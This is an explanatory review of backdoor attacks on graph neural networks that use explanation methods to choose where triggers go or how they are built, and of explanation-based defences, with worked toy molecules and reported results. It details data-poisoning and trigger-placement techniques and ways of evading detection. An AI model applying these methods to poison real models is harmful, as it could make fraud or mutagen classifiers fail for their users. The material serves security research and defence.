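# Explanation-based backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, and the defences built on the same explanations

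## How graph neural networks, backdoors and explanation methods work

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes in a graph, which is a set of nodes, such as payments or atoms, and the edges that join them. Researchers have applied GNNs to fraud detection, malware analysis and drug discovery. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a small pattern, called the trigger, in part of the training data. The trained model then assigns inputs that contain the trigger to a class the attacker chose, and classifies other inputs as a clean model would. An explanation method, or explainer, scores how much each part of a graph contributed to one output of an already trained model.

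Backdoor research began to draw on explainers in 2021, when Xu, Xue and Picek's *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* used them to decide where to place a trigger. Defenders have since searched explanations for traces of a trigger, as Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) do in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*. Researchers still disagree about whether explanations help attackers or defenders more, or are too fragile to help either. Much of the disagreement depends on how graph neural networks pass information along edges and on what exactly an explainer measures.

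### Message passing

Every node starts with a vector of features. For an atom the features may record the element, and for a payment, the number of other payments linked to it. The network then runs the features through a stack of layers, and each layer performs the same three operations, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, call message, aggregate and update. Each node sends its neighbours a message computed from its current vector. Each node then pools the messages that arrive, for instance by summing or averaging them, and combines the pooled message with its own vector to produce a new one. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write the whole layer as

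$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Bigl(W^{(l)}\cdot\phi\bigl(h_v^{(l)},\{h_u^{(l)}:u\in N(v)\}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ at layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ does the pooling, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After one layer a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two it reflects their neighbours as well. In a network of $L$ layers, nothing more than $L$ steps away can reach a node.

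A toy molecule has three carbon atoms in a row (C1, C2 and C3), a nitrogen atom N attached to C3, and two oxygen atoms (O1 and O2) attached to the nitrogen. Each atom has a single feature, which is 1 for oxygen, 0.2 for carbon and 0 for nitrogen. The network's one layer adds up the features of each atom's neighbours, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. The nitrogen's neighbours sum to 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2, so the nitrogen ends with 1.2. Every other atom ends with zero.

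What happens next depends on the task. In node classification the network reads a label off each node's final vector. In graph classification it first pools all the final vectors into one, a step that the literature calls the readout, and labels the graph as a whole. The toy network sums its six values to get 1.2 and turns the total into a probability that the molecule is mutagenic, that is, liable to damage DNA:

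$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4\times1.2-2)}}\approx0.94$$

Molecules are a standard case of graph classification. The Mutagenicity collection that Xu and colleagues used has 4,337 of them, averaging about 30 atoms each, and chemists know that the nitro group, one nitrogen with two oxygens, makes many molecules mutagenic. Fraud detection can be either node classification or graph classification. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) classified the nodes of a single Bitcoin network of 5,664 transactions as legitimate or illicit. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) cut 658 small graphs out of Bitcoin data, each holding one transaction and those that exchange currency with it, and classified each graph as a whole.

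The two forms differ in how far a trigger's effect can spread. Each molecule is a separate graph, so a trigger inside one affects only that molecule. In a transaction network, the attacker's nodes share a graph with everyone else's, and a trigger can affect any node within as many steps as the graph neural network has layers. Test nodes are also often present in the graph during training, though without their labels.

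### What makes a model backdoored

A backdoor has to satisfy two conditions. Write $\Phi_o$ for the clean model, $\Phi$ for the backdoored one, $G$ for an ordinary graph, $G_{g_t}$ for the same graph with the trigger $g_t$ in it, and $y_t$ for the target class, the class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues then state the attacker's objective as

$$\Phi(G_{g_t})=y_t,\qquad \Phi(G)=\Phi_o(G)$$

The left-hand condition makes the attack effective, and the right-hand condition hides it from an owner who tests the model on clean data. For node classification, the trigger may consist of altered features. The conditions then become $\Phi(v,x_t;G)=y_t$ and $\Phi(v,x;G)=\Phi_o(v,x;G)$, where $x$ is the ordinary feature vector of node $v$ and $x_t$ is the altered one.

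No real attack meets both conditions perfectly, so researchers measure how far each one holds. The attack success rate takes $n$ test inputs that do not belong to the target class, puts the trigger in each, and counts the share that the backdoored model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{Attack success rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl(\Phi(G_{g_t,i})=y_t\bigr)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The clean accuracy drop is $\Phi_o$'s accuracy on untriggered test inputs minus $\Phi$'s accuracy on the same inputs. The attacker wants a success rate close to 100% and a drop close to zero.

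Most attackers in this literature insert the backdoor by poisoning the model's training data. They add the trigger to some of the training examples, and the share they change is the poisoning rate. Someone, often the unsuspecting victim, then trains the network on the poisoned and clean examples together. Because the poisoned examples all contain the trigger and carry the target label, the network learns to associate the two, and at test time the attacker only has to insert the trigger again.

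In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples to the target class. For example, an illicit transaction containing a trigger is labelled legitimate, which a manual check of the labels could reveal. In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only into examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct. However, this is less effective at training the network to rely on the trigger, because the network could classify those examples correctly from their ordinary features.

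### The first attacks

Two groups posted backdoor attacks on graph neural networks in June 2020, and each describes its own as the first. Zhang and colleagues attacked graph classification using a random subgraph as the trigger. They generated it with the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of nodes independently with a fixed probability, 0.8 by default. A fully connected trigger would have been simpler, but a defender could search for such a dense cluster. To insert a trigger of $t$ nodes, they picked $t$ random nodes in the host graph and replaced the edges among them with the trigger's edges. By default, the trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, and they poisoned 5% of the training graphs. For the Bitcoin graphs, which average fewer than twelve nodes, this means a three-node trigger in about 22 of 438 training graphs.

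The attack success rate was 78% on Bitcoin transactions, 82% on Twitter accounts, where the task was to spot fake users, and 75% on scientific collaborations. Clean accuracy on Bitcoin fell from 73% to 70%. Without any trigger, a clean network already misclassified 40% of the illicit Bitcoin transactions as legitimate, so the backdoor roughly doubled the attacker's chances there. On Twitter, where this baseline was 19%, it more than quadrupled them.

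When Zhang and colleagues drew a fresh random trigger for every graph, the attack's success rate on Twitter fell only from 82% to 81%, which suggests that the network had learned a kind of structure rather than one exact shape. They also varied the trigger's position. On Twitter, the success rate was 82% with random nodes, 68% with the nodes that had the most edges, 55% with those that had the fewest, and 28% with a densely connected group. Position made almost no difference on the collaboration graphs, and on Bitcoin the nodes with the fewest edges did slightly better than random ones. Position can therefore matter a great deal, but a rule based on counting edges does not carry over from one dataset to another. Xu and colleagues used explainers to choose the position. One of their proposals, least-important placement, puts the trigger where the clean model's importance scores are lowest.

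Xi and colleagues chose a different route into the victim's system. Many developers start from a network that somebody else has trained, and in this attack, GTA (for graph trojaning attack), the attacker publishes such a network with the backdoor already in its weights. The attacker also replaces the fixed trigger with a small neural network that designs a trigger for each graph separately, covering both the edges and the node features. Training alternates between two goals:

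$$g_t^*=\arg\min_{g_t}\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*(g_t),g_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(g_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,g_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the published network. The loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when triggered graphs have internal vectors close to those of the target class, and $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is small when clean graphs keep the vectors that the original network gave them. Because both losses use internal vectors, the attacker does not need to know which classifier the victim will later add to the network.

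Tailored triggers helped most in the large transaction network, where GTA reached a success rate of 89.7%, against 68.6% for a single optimised trigger used everywhere, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. On molecules, the gain depended on the dataset. When the attacker had 1% of the victim's data, GTA reached 98.0% against 95.5% on the AIDS compound dataset, and 99.8% against 85.5% on the Toxicant dataset. The advantage may not be general, because Downer and colleagues cite a later comparison by Guan and colleagues in which GTA performed about as well as random triggers.

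### Four explainers

An explainer takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and scores the importance of every node, edge or feature. Many explainers also return an explanatory subgraph, the small part of the graph that is enough to produce the prediction. Explainers differ in how they compute the scores.

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a small subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$ that tells us as much as possible about the prediction $Y$. Formally it maximises their mutual information,

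$$MI(Y,(G_S,X_S))=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,X=X_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network's weights stay fixed during the search, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the task reduces to finding the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer therefore gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, the edge mask, and multiplies the graph's edges by it. It starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent on

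$$\min_M\;-\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}(y=c)\,\log P_\Phi\bigl(Y=y\mid G=A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\bigr)$$

in which $A$ is the table of edges, $M$ the raw mask, $\sigma$ the function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and $C$ the number of classes. In plain terms, the mask should keep the predicted class as probable as it can. Left to itself this loss has no reason to drop harmless edges, so Ying and colleagues add a penalty on the total size of the mask and another on its entropy, which pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. At the end a threshold discards the weak edges, and whatever remains is the explanatory subgraph. A second mask can do the same for features.

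On real molecules, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the nitro group, as a chemist would expect. One weakness is that it gives edges fractional weights, such as 0.4, which no actual graph has. In their survey of explainers, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn that such values can introduce new meaning or noise into the input.

Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, explain a node's label by its features. The method gathers all nodes within $N$ steps of the node in question, records their features and the probabilities that the network gives them, and fits a simpler model to this local sample. The simpler model, HSIC Lasso, compares the sampled nodes in pairs. One matrix, $\bar L$, records how alike each pair's predictions are, and for every feature $k$ another matrix, $\bar K^{(k)}$, records how alike the pair are in that feature.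 The fit chooses non-negative weights $\beta_k$ by solving

$$\min_{\beta\ge0}\;\tfrac12\Bigl\lVert\bar L-\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\bar K^{(k)}\Bigr\rVert_F^2+\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

The squared term is small when a weighted sum of the feature matrices reproduces the pattern in the predictions, and the penalty $\rho$ drives most weights to zero. If two features carry the same information, one of them tends to drop out. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. For a suspicious payment, GraphLIME might return the few attributes that best separate fraudulent from legitimate payments nearby. It does not score edges or apply to graph classification. It also does not test the effect of altering a feature, so a high weight shows only that the feature varies with the predictions nearby, and changing the feature might not change the label.

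Edges and features seldom act alone, which is the motive behind SubgraphX, the method of Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. It begins with the whole graph and removes nodes one after another, exploring many orders of removal with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well so far. Each candidate subgraph $G_i$ receives a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The candidate counts as one player, each node outside it as another, and $P$ is the set of all players:

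$$\phi(G_i)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{G_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{G_i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket at the end is the rise in the network's output $f$ when the candidate joins a coalition $S$ of other nodes, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which players could join. Because a network of $L$ layers passes no information further than $L$ steps, SubgraphX counts only players within that distance, and it samples coalitions when there are still too many to evaluate. Even so, it needs much more computation than the other explainers described here.

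Gradient sensitivity is the oldest of the four methods and needs the least computation. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) adapted it from image models. The method scores an input $x$ by the squared norm of the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to $x$, $S(x)\propto\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2$, which takes one backward pass through the network. The score measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, but edges are either present or absent, so they don't change by tiny amounts. The score also fails when the network is already nearly certain, because the output is then so flat that a small change to even a decisive edge barely affects it.

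### Fidelity and a worked example

Nobody knows the true explanation for most predictions, so researchers test an explanation on the network itself. One test removes the explanatory subgraph and the other keeps nothing else. For $N$ graphs, with $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ as the probability of the predicted class $y_i$ and $G_i^S$ as the explanatory subgraph, the two kinds of fidelity are

$$\text{Fidelity}_+=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i\setminus G_i^S)_{y_i}\bigr)$$

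$$\text{Fidelity}_-=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^S)_{y_i}\bigr)$$

According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a high Fidelity+ means that the subgraph was necessary for the prediction, and a low Fidelity− means that it was sufficient. Other versions of these metrics replace the probability with a count of correct labels or a distance between probability vectors. Downer and colleagues use distances, and their backdoor detector uses the gap between the two fidelities as one of its signals.

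The toy molecule from above has five bonds. Suppose GNNExplainer stops at the mask weights in the middle column. The right-hand column gives the squared gradient of the probability with respect to each bond, calculated from the network's formula.

| Bond | Mask weight | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| C1–C2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C2–C3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| C3–N | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| N–O1 | 0.93 | 0.047 |
| N–O2 | 0.91 | 0.047 |

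With a threshold of 0.5, the explanatory subgraph consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. If these bonds are deleted but the atoms are kept, the nitrogen receives only 0.2 from its carbon neighbour, less than the 1 that is subtracted. The total falls to zero and the probability to 0.12, so Fidelity+ is 0.94 − 0.12 = 0.82. If only those two bonds are kept, the nitrogen receives 2 and ends with 1. The probability is then 0.88, and Fidelity− is 0.94 − 0.88 = 0.06. The explanation is close to ideal and misses only the small contribution of the carbon.

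SubgraphX would give a similar result. The only other player within one step of the nitro group is C3. The group raises the output by 0.76 when added alone and by 0.82 when C3 is already present. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.79. The gradients rank the bonds in the same order, but they would shrink if the network became more confident. At a probability of 0.999, every squared gradient in the table would be thousands of times smaller, although the same two bonds would still determine the label.

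Real explainers do not always score so well. A survey by Yuan and colleagues compared several at the same sparsity, with each explanation leaving out 70% of the graph. On a set of drug molecules, GNNExplainer had a Fidelity+ of 0.106, below the 0.121 of a random choice, while SubgraphX reached 0.452. GNNExplainer beat chance on Fidelity−, where lower is better, with 0.165 against 0.217. It also clearly beat chance on a node-classification task, with a Fidelity+ of 0.293 against 0.188. Three of the survey's four authors also designed SubgraphX, so the ranking calls for some caution. GNNExplainer's poor Fidelity+ on whole graphs still matters here, because Xu and colleagues use it to place triggers in graphs and Downer and colleagues use it to look for them.

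Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that both fidelity tests give the network graphs unlike those in its training data. In their example, the explanation is a nitro group with just two edges, far fewer than a whole molecule has. If the output changes on such a fragment, the cause may be the missing information or just the unfamiliar input, and the fidelity formulas don't distinguish between them.

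Every score in the table describes one particular network. Suppose that in the training data a carbon–nitrogen bond occurs only next to a nitro group. A network from another training run could rely on that bond instead and label every training molecule just as well. For that network, the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the same molecule would score near zero, and deleting them would give a Fidelity+ of zero. Yuan and colleagues decline to recommend a measure that rewards agreement between explanations of different accurate models, because such models may rely on different relationships in the data. Poisoning changes the training data and therefore the network, so nodes may rank differently in the backdoored model than in the clean model an attacker used to rank them.

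## The case that explanations help attackers choose where a trigger goes

An attacker who has designed a trigger must still choose which nodes of each graph will carry it. In a July 2021 workshop paper, Xu and colleagues criticised the two existing ways of making that choice and proposed using an explainer instead.

The simplest way is to pick nodes at random, as Zhang and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues object that a random trigger will probably land on a part of the graph that matters for the prediction, and that a defender could then detect it easily. A rough calculation supports the first half of this objection. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, three of which form the nitro group that decides its label, and the trigger takes over six atoms at random. The probability that it misses the nitro group is

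$$\frac{\binom{27}{6}}{\binom{30}{6}}=\frac{24\times23\times22}{30\times29\times28}\approx0.50$$

so about half of all random triggers touch the group, although only one in 200 covers all three of its atoms.

Xi and colleagues instead search each graph for the subgraph that most resembles the trigger, so that replacing it with the trigger changes few edges. Their algorithm, adapted from the graph-matching method VF2, pairs trigger nodes with graph nodes one at a time and backtracks as soon as a partial match is worse than the best complete one so far. Xu and colleagues reject this approach as too slow, because deciding whether one graph contains another is NP-complete and the matching algorithms can take exponential time.

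An explainer takes less than a second to show which nodes the network hardly uses. Xu and colleagues argue that a trigger on those nodes will still work, only slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and be hard to detect.

### Ranking nodes with GNNExplainer

For graph classification, the attacker starts with a network trained on clean data and runs GNNExplainer on each graph chosen for poisoning to score the importance of its nodes. The attacker takes the $t$ nodes with the lowest scores and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's, leaving their edges to the rest of the graph unchanged. The attacker then gives these graphs the target label and retrains the network on them and the clean graphs. At test time, the attacker ranks the nodes of each new graph in the same way before inserting the trigger.

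GNNExplainer scores edges, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they turned edge scores into node scores. One natural method is to sum the weights of each node's edges. In the toy molecule used earlier, this gives 2.15 for the nitrogen, 0.93 and 0.91 for the oxygens, and 0.38, 0.12 and 0.05 for the carbons C3, C2 and C1. Suppose the trigger is three nodes in a row. Least-important placement puts it on the carbons. With C1 in the middle, a C1–C3 bond replaces the C2–C3 bond, and the clean network still gives the molecule a 0.94 probability of being mutagenic. Most-important placement puts the trigger on the nitro group. With O1 in the middle, the nitrogen loses its bond to O2, its final value drops from 1.2 to 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.23, so the trigger changes the clean network's answer even without a backdoor.

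Xu and colleagues trained on two-thirds of the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, about 2,890, and poisoned 5% of those, or roughly 145. The target class was the 1,936 non-mutagenic molecules, so a successful attack makes the model classify a mutagen as harmless. An average molecule has 30 atoms and 31 bonds, and the trigger has a fifth as many nodes, or six. The attacker joins each of the 15 pairs of trigger nodes with probability 0.8, which gives about 12 edges. Six atoms picked at random have on average one bond among them, so a typical poisoned molecule ends up with about 42 bonds instead of 31. Choosing the trigger's position took 0.65 seconds per graph on a laptop processor, or about a minute and a half for all 145.

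### Ranking features with GraphLIME

For node classification, Xu and colleagues proposed a new kind of trigger that overwrites some of a node's features with a fixed value and leaves the edges alone. They used GraphLIME to choose which features to overwrite. Xi and colleagues had earlier replaced a subgraph around the nodes they wanted misclassified.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks. Each node is a paper, and each feature records whether the paper contains a particular word. Cora has 2,708 papers and 1,433 words, and CiteSeer has 3,327 papers and 3,703 words. The trigger sets a tenth of the features to 1, so a poisoned paper appears to contain 143 chosen words in Cora, or 370 in CiteSeer. A fifth of the papers had labels for training, and they poisoned 15% of these, about 81 papers in Cora and 100 in CiteSeer. GraphLIME took 0.06 seconds per paper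 in Cora and 0.09 in CiteSeer.

One weakness of this design is that the trigger sits on a single node, while the network classifies that node partly by its neighbours. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the attack for ignoring this in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, and their version cuts some of the target node's edges to reduce the neighbours' influence. Consistent with this criticism, the original attack did worse on Cora, where a paper has about four neighbours on average, than on CiteSeer, where it has fewer than three, but two datasets are too few to establish the cause.

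### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs a sample of the training data and the ability to alter it, including its labels. Later tests with clean labels gave much weaker results. The attacker also needs access to the clean trained network. GraphLIME needs only the probabilities the network outputs for a node and its neighbours, but GNNExplainer needs gradients from inside the network. Zhang and colleagues' random placement requires no knowledge of the network.

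Xu and colleagues call their attack grey-box and consider it realistic because malicious users can contribute poisoned examples when a developer collects training data from the public. But such users would rarely have a trained copy of the developer's network, which may not exist yet when the data is collected. The attack is more plausible from someone who downloads a published network, retrains it with a backdoor and passes it on.

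An outsider could train a surrogate model and explain that instead. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Motif-Backdoor*. They trained a surrogate on the target model's confidence scores, then ranked nodes by their place in the graph and by how the surrogate's output changed when they dropped each one. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a ranking from one network helps in attacking another.

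### Three placements compared

Xu and colleagues ran every attack with random, most-important and least-important placement. For whole graphs they used GIN, which adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, and GraphSAGE, which usually averages them. For the citation networks they used GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Their second collection of graphs, facebook_ct1, contains 995 graphs of activity in the New Orleans Facebook community. The task is to tell whether the labels on a graph's nodes record something spreading from person to person. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy drop, both in per cent.

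| Dataset and network | Random | Most-important | Least-important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.24 / 2.80 | 93.66 / 1.66 | 97.69 / 2.65 |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100 / 3.93 | 95.35 / 3.32 | 100 / 0.52 |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.73 / 1.03 | 73.55 / 0.58 | 82.24 / 0.65 |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.23 / 2.27 | 67.22 / 2.64 | 69.57 / 2.85 |
| Cora, GAT | 86.01 / 2.23 | 84.11 / 0.66 | 84.22 / 1.95 |
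| CiteSeer, GAT | 96.35 / 1.72 | 95.28 / 1.39 | 96.26 / 1.72 |

Least-important placement beat most-important placement in all six comparisons, by an average of 3.5 points. If the two were equally good and the comparisons were independent, least-important placement would win all six by chance about once in 64 tries. The comparisons aren't quite independent, because some share a dataset. The gap is clearest on Mutagenicity, where it amounts to about 32 of the roughly 800 relevant test molecules with GIN and about 70 with GraphSAGE.

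Random placement is harder to beat, and the attacker can use it without an explainer or a copy of the network. Least-important placement beat it by only 0.9 points on average. Across six comparisons, least-important placement did better twice, both times with GraphSAGE, tied once and did worse three times. As evidence of effectiveness, the abstract cites a success rate above 84% and an accuracy drop below 2.5% when GraphLIME chose the features. Random features also met both thresholds on both datasets, and had the higher success rate each time.

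The differences from random placement are also small enough to be noise. The largest, 5.3 points on facebook_ct1, corresponds to about nine of some 166 test graphs. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size, and results also vary by chance between training runs. Xu and colleagues report average running times, but no repeated runs or standard deviations for the success rates. Two of them, with Gorka Abad, later ran a related experiment ten times in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023), but it did not include random placement. In later detection tests, least-important triggers had a higher success rate than random ones, so there may be a real advantage in some settings.

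Clean accuracy dropped by an average of 1.7 points with least-important placement and 2.3 with random placement. Almost all of this difference comes from one case, GIN on facebook_ct1, and without it the averages are 1.96 and 2.01. Most-important placement had the smallest drop in four of the six comparisons, which is a problem for a method meant to find the best position for both of the attacker's goals.

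The lower success rates are also hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues, unlike Zhang and colleagues, do not report how often a clean network puts the attacker's inputs in the target class. In a two-class task such as facebook_ct1, a network without a backdoor would put some graphs in the target class by mistake, so ordinary errors could account for a good deal of a 64% or 70% success rate.

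### Why random placement is hard to beat

Xu and colleagues suggest that overwriting the most important nodes makes the classes harder to tell apart, which leaves the network less capacity for learning the trigger. Another possible mechanism is that the network can fit the relabelled examples without relying on the trigger. When a trigger destroys the nitro group of a mutagenic molecule and the attacker relabels the molecule as harmless, the new label roughly fits the remaining atoms anyway. Xu and colleagues tested neither mechanism.

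Both mechanisms require the trigger to destroy most of the important part, and random triggers seldom do. In the 30-atom example, half of the random triggers touch the nitro group, but very few cover it. An explainer can therefore help an attacker avoid a bad position, but a random choice usually avoids the worst ones too.

In the citation networks, placing the trigger on the least important features may hardly differ from placing it at random. The penalty that Huang and colleagues built into GraphLIME drives most weights to zero, so most of Cora's 1,433 features may tie, and the 143 "least important" would then be an arbitrary selection from those ties. The most important set may also consist largely of tied features, because so few have any weight. This would explain why all three placements came within two points of each other on both datasets.

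GNNExplainer's rankings may also be unreliable. It did worse than chance on one test of whole-graph explanations in the survey by Yuan and colleagues. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a comparison of explainers, it scored 0.54 for how well it ranked edges in node classification, while multiplying each input by its gradient scored 0.86 and took a small fraction of the time. GNNExplainer's ranking of Mutagenicity's nodes must have carried some information, because otherwise placing the trigger on the most important nodes would have worked as well as placing it at random. But a better explainer might separate the three placements more clearly, and these results don't show whether the near-tie with random placement is due to GNNExplainer or to the idea of using explanations to place triggers.

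Later attacks do not consistently place triggers in unimportant positions. Dong and colleagues deliberately ignore importance when attacking whole graphs, picking trigger nodes at random, but they consider it when choosing which features to alter in attacks on single nodes. *GRAFT* (2026), an attack on graph neural networks used in hardware security, favours significant nodes. It shortlists the nodes with the most edges, then removes each in turn to see how a surrogate model responds. This is similar to Fidelity+, which measures the effect of removing a whole explanation.

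*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which deals with graphs that have several types of node, gives some support for the opposite choice. Its attack uses the nodes with the lowest betweenness, meaning those that lie on the fewest shortest paths between other nodes. But on two of the three datasets, nodes with high betweenness or many edges worked almost as well, which surprised the researchers. Neither attack used GNNExplainer or GraphLIME to choose its positions.

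### Speed

The explainer is certainly fast enough to use. At 0.65 seconds per graph, it is slightly slower than random placement, which takes practically no time. Xu and colleagues did not time the similarity search, so we can't tell whether the explainer is faster than that. They also made no comparison with the published attacks of Zhang and colleagues or Xi and colleagues, because the code for those was not public.

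The search time depends mainly on the size of the trigger. A trigger of $t$ nodes can match a graph of $n$ nodes in at most $n(n-1)\cdots(n-t+1)$ ways. For three nodes in a 30-atom molecule this is 24,360, which a computer can check easily. For six nodes it is about 428 million. An average facebook_ct1 graph has 96 nodes and its trigger has 19, so there are more than $10^{36}$ possible matches, far too many to search even if the algorithm discards most of them early. The objection is therefore sound for triggers as large as the ones in these experiments. But Xi and colleagues used three-node triggers for whole graphs by default, and their search was practical even on program graphs that averaged 606 nodes.

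### Concealment

Xu and colleagues argue that explanations help the attacker even though the resulting placement nearly ties with random placement. If a trigger works just as well on nodes that don't matter, the attacker can put it there and is less likely to be caught. This is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on concealment, and they ran no detector. They left defences based on explainers to future work.

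Their argument assumes a defender who concentrates on the parts of a graph that matter most to the prediction. A defender who uses a trusted clean network to find those parts, and looks nowhere else, would miss a trigger placed in the least important part of the graph. But a defender who has only the backdoored network will get different importance scores, because that network has already learned to respond to the trigger.

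Other defenders would not need importance scores. In Mutagenicity, the trigger's six atoms have on average four bonds each to the other five. Carbon can form four bonds in total and hydrogen only one, so a simple check of chemical plausibility would catch many poisoned molecules wherever the trigger was. In the citation networks, most papers contain only a small part of the vocabulary, so a defender could look for papers that contain unusually many of its words.

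The similarity search offers some protection against checks of this kind, because it looks for a place where the trigger changes little. Xi and colleagues reported that their triggers changed the average number of edges per node by less than 0.016. By the arithmetic above, the six-node trigger raises that average in a Mutagenicity molecule from about 2.0 to 2.8. Some of the difference is due to the larger trigger. But GNNExplainer ranks nodes by their effect on the prediction, regardless of how many edges the trigger will change, so it does not replace the slower search as a way to keep those changes small.

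## The case that explanations help attackers design the trigger itself

In the attacks described so far, the attacker uses an explainer to choose where to put the trigger, which is a random subgraph or a fixed feature value. An attacker can also use an explainer to design the trigger, either by copying a pattern the network already relies on or by training a new pattern until the network relies on it. The evidence for training is much stronger, mainly because of BA-Logic, the attack in Zhang, Ma and Dai's *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026). BA-Logic works even when the attacker cannot change any labels, a restriction under which most earlier attacks fail.

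### Copying a pattern from an explanation

Yang and colleagues describe an attack by Wang, Liu, Sheng and Li (2024) whose trigger is an explanatory subgraph. The attacker runs SubgraphX locally to find subgraphs that account for the target class, chooses one as the trigger, and uses SubgraphX again to decide where to insert it. Because the trigger already contains evidence for the target class, the network should easily learn to associate it with that class. According to Yang and colleagues, the trigger changes the graph's structure very little and preserves its statistical properties, whereas a dense random subgraph is easier to notice.

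The toy molecule shows a difficulty with this idea. Suppose the target class is "mutagenic", so the trigger is the nitro group. The clean toy network gives a plain carbon chain a 0.12 probability of being mutagenic, and attaching a nitro group raises this to 0.94. The trigger changes the prediction without any poisoning, so a high attack success rate would not show that there is a backdoor. The new prediction may even be correct, since nitro groups can make a molecule mutagenic. A fair test would also insert the trigger into a clean network's inputs and count how often this alone produces the target class.

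The method also requires a target class that has a characteristic subgraph. The toy network classifies a molecule as harmless when it has no nitro group, so no particular subgraph explains that prediction and SubgraphX would find little for an attacker to copy. An attacker who wants a mutagen classified as harmless, as Xu and colleagues did, might face this problem with real molecules too.

A typical pattern may not make the best trigger. Yang and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues found in *Motif-Backdoor* that triggers worked better when their distribution differed from that of normal subgraphs. This makes sense if the attacker can change labels. A rare pattern that always appears with the target label is a reliable clue, while a common one also appears in clean graphs, some of which have other labels. The attacker may therefore face a trade-off between a trigger that the network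 learns easily and one that a defender overlooks.

Chen and colleagues (2022; also described by Yang and colleagues) use explanations to shape a feature trigger for single nodes. They train a generator together with the graph neural network to produce a different set of altered features for each target node. The generator prioritises the feature dimensions that an explainer identifies as most important to that node. The attacker also removes some of the edges that the explainer marks as critical, to reduce the influence of other nodes. For instance, if a network averages a node's features with those of four neighbours, the node's own features make up a fifth of the result. Cutting two edges raises this to a third, and the explainer helps the attacker choose the two that would have counteracted the trigger most.

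This attack requires a good deal of control, because the attacker must take part in training and be able to delete existing edges. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for it or for the attack based on SubgraphX, and Zhang, Ma and Dai include neither attack in their comparisons.

Several other attacks use important parts of the input. Yang and colleagues describe one by Xing and colleagues that builds triggers from features strongly associated with a label, and one by Zhao and colleagues that adds a faint signal to the important frequency bands of important features. *GNNHacker*, by Wu, Luo and colleagues, combines saliency analysis, which ranks parts of an input by their effect on the output, with joint optimisation to reduce the computation that subgraph attacks need. All three attacks depart from the 2021 advice to put a trigger in the parts of the input that least affect the network's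 output.

### Why attacks fail when the labels are correct

The 2021 attack relies on changed labels. Xia, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* that simple filtering easily detects such blatantly mislabelled examples. Explanations can help detect them, because an explanatory subgraph that belongs to one class looks odd under the label of another. Xu and Picek kept the labels correct in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2022), partly for this reason. In many settings, the attacker cannot change labels anyway. For example, someone who registers fake accounts on a social network can connect them to other users but cannot edit the labels that moderators assign.

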